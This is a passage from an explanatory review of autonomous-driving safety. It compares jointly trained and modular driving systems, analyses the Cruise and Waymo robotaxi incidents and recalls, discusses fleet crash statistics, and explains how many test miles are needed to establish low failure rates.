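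The team first trained tracking and mapping for 6 passes through the data, then everything together for 20, because this was more stable. Each module also had its own training targets, so UniAD still outputs boxes, maps and forecasts that a person can look at. In use, a hand-written correction step moves the planned path away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied.

The team trained versions without some of the tasks to find out which ones helped. The collision rate here is the share of plans that would have overlapped another road user in the recording.

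| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks as separate outputs from shared image features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion and planning, connected | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five tasks, connected | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Perception scores were almost the same in the full model as when each task was trained alone. Tracking rose from 0.348 to 0.358, and lane mapping fell from 0.305 to 0.302. UniAD was worse than a specialised system at mapping lane dividers and crossings. The gains came later in the sequence, where the motion module's forecast errors fell by 9.7 per cent when it could use tracking and mapping.

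The large drop in collisions in the last row may be partly due to the correction step, which needs the occupancy forecasts but was not part of the joint training. In a separate comparison, adding that step alone cut the average collision rate from 0.73 to 0.53 per cent.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes a later model that does without UniAD's hand-labelled 3D tasks. It reports a collision rate of 0.43 per cent three seconds ahead, compared with 0.71 per cent for UniAD, so a jointly trained model can score well without those tasks. These were all open-loop results, though, which are a poor guide to how a model drives.

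### Seeing an obstacle and hitting it

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) put UniAD in control of a simulated car. They also tested VAD, a similar model that represents the scene with lines and points. Their simulator, trained on 14 recorded drives, produced realistic camera images from new positions. The team added a vehicle that would be hit in about four seconds if the car kept its speed and steering. This vehicle was stationary in the car's lane, coming towards the car or crossing from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small variations.

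For comparison, they wrote a simple driver that used the models' own perception. It kept a constant speed and braked if perception detected anything in a four-metre-wide corridor that the car would reach within two seconds. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Driver | Stationary | Oncoming | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network's own plan | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
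| VAD, network's own plan | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| UniAD with correction step | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD with correction step | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's perception | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Braking rule with VAD's perception | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

The braking rule avoided most stationary vehicles, so the models' perception was good enough to brake for them. The rule failed in the other scenarios partly because braking can't avoid an oncoming car. Within 25 metres, UniAD detected the stationary vehicle at least 97 per cent of the time, but its network usually planned to drive on. VAD had been trained with penalties for plans that contradicted its own perception and forecasts, but what it learned from them did not carry over to these emergencies.

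The correction step helped most with stationary vehicles. But it moved each point on the path separately and did not properly account for the car's size, so some corrections were too small. In other runs, it moved the points to the wrong side of the obstacle, and the car steered into the obstacle and accelerated.

These scenarios are deliberately extreme, so the percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving. The simulator left out pedestrians and rain, and the other vehicle never reacted. Poor simulated images probably don't explain the crashes, since UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on real images and 0.489 on simulated ones. The result counts against the claim that divisions between parts cause the safety problems, because joint training had connected perception to the planner and the planner still made little use of perception's output.

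A newer model did better, but by less than its size might suggest. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports an average collision rate of 59.4 per cent in the same simulator for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is still higher than the 50.7 per cent that VAD averaged with its hand-written correction.

### Higher scores on familiar roads

Closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive show much more progress. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list these results among others:

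| Model | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 42.35 | 15.00% |
| UniAD | 45.81 | 16.36% |
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.15 | 70.00% |
| TFv6 | 94.70 | 82.1% |

TFv6 comes from the work of Nguyen and colleagues described earlier. The models learned from different experts, so the table can't show how much of the progress came from joint training.

A model can also get a high driving score despite many crashes. According to Wang and colleagues, hitting another vehicle multiplies the score for that route by 0.60, so a model that finishes every route but hits a vehicle on one in ten scores 96. The success rate gives a better idea of how often something goes wrong. Each route contains a dangerous situation, however, so hitting a vehicle on one in ten routes doesn't mean the model would crash on one in ten ordinary trips.

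The test program can distort the scores. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that, in some scenarios, Bench2Drive's standard controller overrode the model's steering more than half the time and steered towards the next point on the route instead. Without this override, on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed. A program that ignored all sensors and drove towards the route points at 5 metres per second scored 48.57. The paper also reports that UniAD's planner made little use of the model's good perception and prediction, which is consistent with the collisions in the other simulator.

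This subset has only ten routes, and the same group's two papers give different figures for UniAD's original score on it, 53.42 and 45.12, so differences of a few points mean little.

Models may also do well in tests because they trained on similar scenes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* notes that Bench2Drive tests models in towns where they trained. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured this effect in *Fail2Drive* with 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair had the same road and traffic, but one contained something new, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian or a road blocked by hay bales. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent of its original value on the routes with something new. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent.

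One of the seven, PlanT 2.0, received the true positions of all objects, but its success rate still fell from 85.0 to 58.0 per cent in unfamiliar scenes. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed. The success rate of a hand-written program given the true scene fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent, but the team had extended the program to handle the new scenes, so this result mainly shows that the routes could be driven.

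*UniTeD* (2026) provides more direct evidence for joint training. It compares separate and unified versions of perception and planning with the same type of planner, and the unified version scored 2.8 points higher on NAVSIM. The gain is modest, and the test gives the car little or no feedback from its own driving.

### Current models for cars and robot arms

Companies now often start from a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, and train it to output movements as well. The result is called a vision-language-action model. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one for driving. The model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A separate decoder turns the model's output into a path for about the next six seconds.

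Nvidia trained its driving model on explanations that tie each decision to something visible in the scene, then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning and make it match the path the model planned. Nvidia reports that in closed-loop simulation the car left the road 35 per cent less often than with a version that only planned paths, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often the car still failed. The model also ran in a test car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to respond.

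Waymo's jointly trained system is more structured than a single network. According to Waymo's 2025 description of its "foundation model", the parts exchange learned features as well as explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it. EMMA, a Waymo research model from 2024, came closer to a single network by turning camera images into a path written as text. It could process only a few images at a time and did not use lidar or radar.

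Robot arms use similar models. π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a vision-language model to a smaller network that produces up to 50 movement commands a second. Its successor, π0.5 (2025), first generates a text description of the next step, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) runs a large model in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot, with about a quarter of a second between an image and the resulting movement.

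Developers of robot arms controlled by a single model mostly report how often the arms finish a task, such as folding laundry, which is weak evidence about safety near people. One such model, π0, could carry out about half a second of movement before using a new image. A person's hand moving at 1 metre per second covers half a metre in that time, so another system would have to stop the arm.

### How many examples a single model needs

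Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), two researchers at Mobileye, argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that a system without meaningful parts could need far too much data. If a car fails once in a billion situations, engineers testing it have to observe about a billion situations to see one failure. Confirming a failure rate of ε therefore takes around 1/ε examples, and the researchers expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

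Now suppose that a crash happens only if three safeguards fail at once. If their failure probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

probability of a crash ≤ c³ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here c limits how much more likely one safeguard is to fail when others have failed, and equals 1 if failures are independent. If each safeguard fails once in a million situations and c is 1.1, the crash probability is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

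By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, engineers could establish all three failure rates with 95 per cent confidence from about 16 million examples without a failure. Confirming the crash probability directly would take around 10¹⁸ examples. Each further safeguard multiplies the number of examples needed for direct confirmation by about a million but hardly changes the number needed to establish the separate failure rates, so they call the difference exponential.

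The weak point in this calculation is c. If, for illustration, one scene in a billion makes all three safeguards fail, the crash probability is at least 10⁻⁹, hundreds of millions of times the calculated limit. The 16 million examples would probably not include such a scene. They might contain about 16 failures of the first safeguard, far too few to show that the second fails in only one in a million of those cases. So engineers can't use the data behind the separate failure rates to show that the failures are nearly independent, and have to justify that in some other way.

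They also assume that the car almost never fails when all its parts work properly, and compare such failures to a sudden tyre blowout. In the merge collision described earlier, every part met its specification but the car still crashed. The argument therefore leaves out much of the combination effect. Their employer also sells driving systems built from separate parts.

Later theoretical results on how many examples training needs are more mixed. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyzes models that apply the same learned step repeatedly, as a language model does when it writes one word after another. For a broad class of these models, it proves that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps if the training data include every intermediate step. If the data include only the final answers, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion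 to the number of steps, not exponentially.

Even so, learning from final answers alone can take many more examples than learning with intermediate steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves an upper limit on the increase. For ten steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the limit is roughly 40,000 times the number needed with intermediate steps and a stricter error target. The actual figure may be far lower, and *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs cases where the final answer is easier to learn than the steps. Learning from final answers alone can also take an impractical amount of computing even when each step is easy to learn, according to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026). Perception, prediction and planning are different tasks, so none of these results applies directly to a car.

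End-to-end models have kept improving with scale. Nvidia reports consistent gains as Alpamayo-R1 grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the Waymo research described earlier also suggests that scale helps. These results are evidence against an early limit on what end-to-end training can achieve. The testing problem remains, because confirming a very low failure rate still takes a very large number of examples. Continued improvement can also become impractical if errors fall as slowly as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assumed in their later paper.

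The 2016 argument also applies less to models such as UniAD, which train on intermediate targets as well as the final path. Engineers can train a network jointly and still give it detailed labels, or use it as one of several safeguards.

### What engineers can no longer check

Joint training makes it harder to trace a failure to its cause. UniAD displays boxes and forecasts, but its planner works from the learned numbers behind them. In one example from Hu, Yang and colleagues, UniAD still planned a reasonable path although its tracker missed objects. In the simulated emergencies, it planned a dangerous path even though the display was right. An engineer who checks only the boxes therefore can't tell what the planner used, and a perception contract for the boxes wouldn't guarantee a safe plan.

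Perfect-information substitution also becomes difficult, because nobody knows the true value of a learned feature, so engineers have nothing to substitute. They can retrain the whole model after a crash, but this may change its behaviour in other situations, so they have to test the complete car again.

Joint training lets uncertainty pass between the parts and trains them for a common purpose, which would have helped with several of the perception failures described earlier. But it also removes the separate tests that engineers would use to find out whether the remaining failures come from perception, prediction or planning.

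### Keeping some parts separate

Many designers compromise by training one model but keeping some outputs that people can check. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' planner, CLAP-AD, learns the car's path by imitation, then scores a range of speeds on collision risk, stopping at red lights, and stopping at stop signs. In training, the score for a red light or stop sign falls from 1 at speeds that let the car stop comfortably to 0 at speeds that would require it to brake too hard. The planner rejects any speed that scores too low on any of the three criteria, and brakes if no speeds are left.

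Replacing UniAD's planner with CLAP-AD raised its Bench2Drive score from 45.81 to 74.29, which suggests that much of UniAD's weakness lay in how it used its perception. The same change slightly lowered the score of TFv6, which was already much stronger, from 94.70 to 92.30. If a car runs a red light, an engineer can check whether the traffic-light score was wrong. But the network predicts that score from the same perception, so if perception misses the light, the score will probably be wrong too.

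Alpamayo-R1's written explanations have a similar weakness. Nvidia reports that reinforcement learning made the explanations 37 per cent more consistent with the car's paths, so the two did not always match before. An investigator can use an explanation as a clue but can't assume it gives the real cause of what the car did.

An independent checker can protect against more of the model's mistakes if the two fail in different situations. A checker that shares the model's cameras and learned features will tend to miss the same obstacles, so multiplying the two failure rates greatly underestimates how often both fail together. A checker with its own sensors and a separately trained network is more likely to detect those obstacles. But engineers then have to specify a boundary between two systems again, including a rule for when the checker may override the driving model, which Uber and Volvo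 lacked in Tempe.

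## What robotaxi crashes and recalls show

Robotaxi companies have put combined systems like these on public streets, and detailed records exist for a few of their failures. In two of them, a crash in San Francisco and a series of illegal passes of school buses, several parts worked as designed but the car still did something dangerous.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to look for the technical causes, and included Exponent's analysis, with many passages blacked out, in a report filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi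 Crash*, pieced together a single timeline from that report. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car is travelling at about 5.5 mph. |
| −7.7 | The car's software predicts that she will cross its lane. The car keeps accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
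| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
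| 1.83 | The car moves off again. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The robotaxi's perception system tracked the woman for about 35 seconds and labelled her correctly until the Nissan hit her. The robotaxi also correctly predicted that she would leave its lane in time. Koopman objects to how the planner used that forecast, because the car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane. He thinks this may have broken a California rule on slowing down for people in crosswalks. A more accurate predictor would not have helped, because the forecast was correct. The planner needed to leave a margin for surprises. Koopman points out, for example, that she might have seen the Nissan and run back.

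The next weakness lay between prediction and planning. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. The software checked whether either would enter the car's path, and neither was forecast to do so. According to Exponent, it did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other. No part of the system had been assigned to predict where a person might land after a collision in the next lane. Some Cruise employees later called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

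The car had very little time once she was in its lane. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, which is exactly when she landed. Koopman concludes that this was enough time only if the car reacted instantly. Braking when the Nissan hit her would have given the car two more seconds. Exponent says even this might not have prevented the collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Exponent also concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her, since people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and then need more than a second to brake.

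The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car was hit. The car's own body blocked most of the lidar's view of the woman, leaving only a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact like this one. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so after standing still for about a twentieth of a second it drove on to find a place to stop.

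The map clearly contained an error, but it is less clear whether the collision software failed to meet its specification. If the specification assumed an accurate track, the software technically met it, because the track was wrong. The planner performed the manoeuvre its designers had chosen for a side impact. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman instead sees functional insufficiencies, meaning that a system can work as built and still be inadequate for the situation.

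Exponent calls the car's mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car where it was, just as correcting either error would have prevented some of the invented merge collisions.

The woman's lower legs were also in view of a side camera the whole time she was under the car, but the perception system detected them only briefly and didn't track them. The car stopped because her body resisted its motion and made the wheel speeds disagree, which a check on the car's machinery treated as a fault. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet without that check. The check limited the harm from the other parts' mistakes, although it never identified why the wheels were slipping.

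As in the Tempe crash, Cruise's perception software kept losing the woman's label. This did not affect the car's response, because after a collision Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He thinks it is worth waiting briefly for a remote assistant. In the Cruise crash, remote assistants connected to the car within 5 seconds, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly.

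The assistants seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise first rated the crash as minor. Its crisis team confirmed the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. In meetings with state and federal regulators later that day, Cruise employees did not point out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled its software in November.

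### A new predictor and an old rule

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo explained one cause in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

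Waymo's software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then made it move.

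This is the clearest public example of a combination effect in a robotaxi. The older feature caused this behaviour only after Waymo changed the predictions. We can't tell from the filing whether the new predictions were more accurate than the old ones, so we don't know whether this was a self-defeating improvement of the kind Wu and colleagues studied.

This failure resembles the conflict between telephone features that tried to handle the same call. "Don't block a bus" and "stay put while its stop arm is out" are both sensible rules, and they conflict only when the software calculates that the car is in the bus's way. The older predictions apparently seldom led to that result, so it went unnoticed that the software would give priority to the wrong rule. Waymo's fix stopped the car from putting clearing the way ahead of waiting for the bus. The filing mentions no change to the prediction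 method. A test of prediction alone could easily have missed the problem, because the software can correctly predict where a bus driver wants to go when the law still requires the car to wait.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of no collisions, but it had found 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so these citations amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles.

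Citations probably understate the problem, since they cover only violations that someone recorded. The Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes by the time NHTSA wrote to Waymo in November, though they may not all have had this cause. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

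An earlier case in Atlanta may have had a different cause. NHTSA said a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its other side, passing close to students who were getting off. Waymo said the car could not see the stop sign or the flashing lights, according to an unsigned news report, *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*. That sounds like a perception problem, but a planner could also have allowed for lights that the bus was blocking from view.

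### Remote assistance as a part of the system

On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other drivers passed the bus, and the car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another driver passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and one more driver followed it.

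The car's own software had correctly stopped, recognised that it might be facing a school bus with active signals, and asked for help. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't describe the images the assistant received. The design also allowed one wrong answer to set the car moving towards children.

Remote assistance therefore needs a specification like any other part. Cars send assistants the difficult cases, in which glare or distance may also make a bus's lights hard for a person to see. As an invented example, suppose Waymo cars meet 10,000 stopped school buses and send a question about 200 of them. If assistants wrongly answer "no" 1 per cent of the time, as they might with clear pictures, two cars will drive past when they should wait. If the error rate on the difficult cases is 10 per cent, 20 cars will. Because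 of this distribution shift, assistants' accuracy on clear pictures is a poor guide to their accuracy on the questions that cars send.

More illegal passes followed, including one on 25 March described in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo completed the fix.

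The fix may still have worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so a lower rate of incidents could still produce a larger total over the longer period since. NHTSA published neither the number of incidents nor the miles driven. In the January incident, the car did not move until it received the assistant's answer, which suggests a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes a summer when most schools were closed.

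Human assistants can also become a bottleneck, because a team large enough for an ordinary day can be far too small when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dead traffic lights and blocked streets. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo explained at the time that its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that the power cut had produced a backlog of requests.

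Waiting for a person would probably have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but during the power cut it left cars blocking the road. A company can set different rules for the two situations, because there is a much stronger reason to keep a car still when it has just hit someone. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote assistants.

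### Other recalls and inquiries

Some failures fit the simpler explanation that one part made a mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions, and it recalled the software in February 2024. Koopman would call this a new arrangement of ordinary things. The second collision also shows that a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake before anyone has time to correct it.

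In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could make a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) says the recall covered 3,791 vehicles. HeadTopics reports that a car in San Antonio identified water that might be too deep but continued into it at a lower speed. If that account is right, the perception system detected the hazard, and the failure was in how the planner used that information. Waymo first tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Restricting where and when cars drive can prevent a failure before engineers have repaired the part that caused it.

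Waymo cars also drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks that spring, according to HeadTopics. The first car entered a closed ramp in Phoenix. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, but cars in the San Francisco Bay Area then entered construction lanes in May, and the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. The public description could fit a perception system that missed the signs, a map that was out of date, or a planner that gave the closure too little weight.

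On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between the front of that car and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. The Waymo car braked before it hit her, and she had minor injuries.

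The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't show that perception responded late or that the car broke a rule. NHTSA is asking whether the car drove cautiously enough, given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around. Zhang and Fisac studied this problem of hidden road users. With an illustrative reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 5 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 2 metres from 10 mph. If a child steps out 3 metres ahead, a car going 17 mph can't stop in time, however good its sensors are, but one going 10 mph can. But driving at 10 mph past every queue of vehicles would obstruct traffic, so someone has to decide where that much caution is worth the delay.

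NHTSA has also raised a concern about "inappropriate assertiveness" in how cars from Avride, another robotaxi company, drive. An assertive planner depends on other people giving way, so its safety can't be judged from its own behaviour alone.

### Fleet crash rates

These cases drew attention because something went wrong. Across its whole fleet, Waymo's crash record looks much better than that of human drivers. By December 2025, the company claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates, according to NPR. By November 2026, the claimed reduction in serious-injury crashes had grown to 95 per cent, according to HeadTopics.

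Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a more detailed comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They compared crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA with human crashes on similar roads in the same areas. They found 96 per cent fewer injury-reported crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 87 to 99 per cent. They found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers.

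The intersection result is especially relevant because a car crossing an intersection has to detect other vehicles, predict what they will do and choose when to go. If combining these tasks made robots unavoidably more dangerous than human drivers, we would expect to see that danger at intersections.

Insurance claims give another measure that doesn't depend on police reports. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles, 92 per cent fewer than the 26 expected from human drivers. With only two claims, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 72 to 99 per cent, even if the figure for human drivers is exact.

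Waymo employees wrote or helped to write both studies. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. However, both the studies and outsiders rely on Waymo to report how far its cars have driven.

Choosing a fair human benchmark is also difficult. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so police records make human drivers look safer than they are. Researchers can correct for the missing crashes, but only with an estimate. Other differences favour the robotaxis. The cars in the Austin and Santa Monica incidents, for example, were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars with few safety features. That average is the right benchmark for judging robotaxis' overall effect on public safety, but a sober driver in a new car would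 be harder to beat.

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. They include none of the school bus incidents that led to the recall, because the cars didn't hit anyone. Waymo's chief safety officer nevertheless said the company was confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The January video offers some support, since five human drivers also passed the bus, but one morning on one street is weak evidence of how Waymo's cars or human drivers usually behave.

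A fleet can also have a low crash rate despite a large combination effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers crash 10 times in a million miles, and tests of a robot's separate parts lead engineers to expect 1 crash. If the robot crashes 3 times, it is much safer than the human drivers but has two more crashes than the engineers expected. The published comparisons with human drivers can't show that excess because they don't measure the parts. They also count any safety benefit from remote assistants and operating restrictions as part of the driving software's performance.

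A good average safety record also doesn't settle what to do after a serious failure. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive called the San Francisco crash extremely rare and cited the company's overall record when he kept the rest of the fleet running. But every car in that fleet might have responded to a similar impact in the same way.

### Which failures get into the records

People outside the company can rarely tell from public records which part of a system failed. Redactions in the Exponent analysis cover much of its description of how perception and planning worked. Waymo's school bus filing explains how the new predictions and the old feature combined, but leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank. Both Cruise and Waymo had an interest in how people understood the failures. Koopman advises readers to assume that the Cruise documents present the company as favourably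 as possible.

The failures that become public are also unrepresentative. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so a robotaxi that drives past an extended stop arm there is much more likely to be investigated than one that merges too aggressively on a highway. Cases where one part makes up for another's mistake mostly don't become public. The wheel-speed check in San Francisco is on record only because the car had already run someone over. If a planner leaves enough room that a bad speed estimate doesn't cause a crash, the company has nothing to report. Counting crashes and recalls by cause therefore can't show whether combining the parts creates more failures than it prevents.

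## Testing and trusting the whole robot

A company gets crash records only after a release, so it has to test beforehand to judge whether the release will be safe. Tests of separate parts are quick and help engineers locate faults. A perception team can run a new network on millions of stored images overnight, and can choose images of things that cars rarely encounter. But these tests miss failures that arise only when two parts interact. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because new predictions triggered an older rule, and testing either one alone might well have found nothing wrong.

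Tests of the complete car can reveal such failures, but they are slow because a car on the road encounters one situation at a time, and most situations are easy.

### How far a car has to drive

Suppose a car has a serious failure with probability p in each mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If that chance is only 5 per cent, a tester who observes n clean miles can rule out p, and any higher rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so:

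n ≈ 3/p

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

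Fleets have grown since then. The last column of the table uses the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in late 2025.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 weeks |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 6 days |

These are minimum distances, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die, according to Kalra and Paddock. They also point out that the safer a car is, the harder its safety is to measure, because there are fewer failures to count.

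The 200 million miles that Waymo reported in 2026 therefore couldn't show a death rate below the 2013 average, even if nobody had died, but they are more than enough to compare injuries.

The rule is based only on a car's mileage and leaves out everything else engineers know about the car. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so developers already have some confidence in it before it drives. He prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

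### What an update does to old evidence

The 3/p rule also assumes that p stays the same for the whole distance. If engineers change the software halfway, the first half of the miles measures the old version's p. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that new equipment and new service areas cause the same problem.

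For example, a company that drives 2 million miles a week and updates its software every six weeks collects 12 million miles on each version. If nobody dies in those miles, the company can conclude only that the death rate is below 25 per 100 million miles, which is 23 times the rate for human drivers. On this strict view, the company could never collect enough evidence about deaths.

But discarding all the miles driven before an update would waste evidence, since most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to keep some of that evidence. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, consider every set of starting probabilities that fits those beliefs, and report the lowest confidence that any of those sets produces.

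*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The company wants to claim that the car fails in at most 1 of 1,000 summer scenarios.

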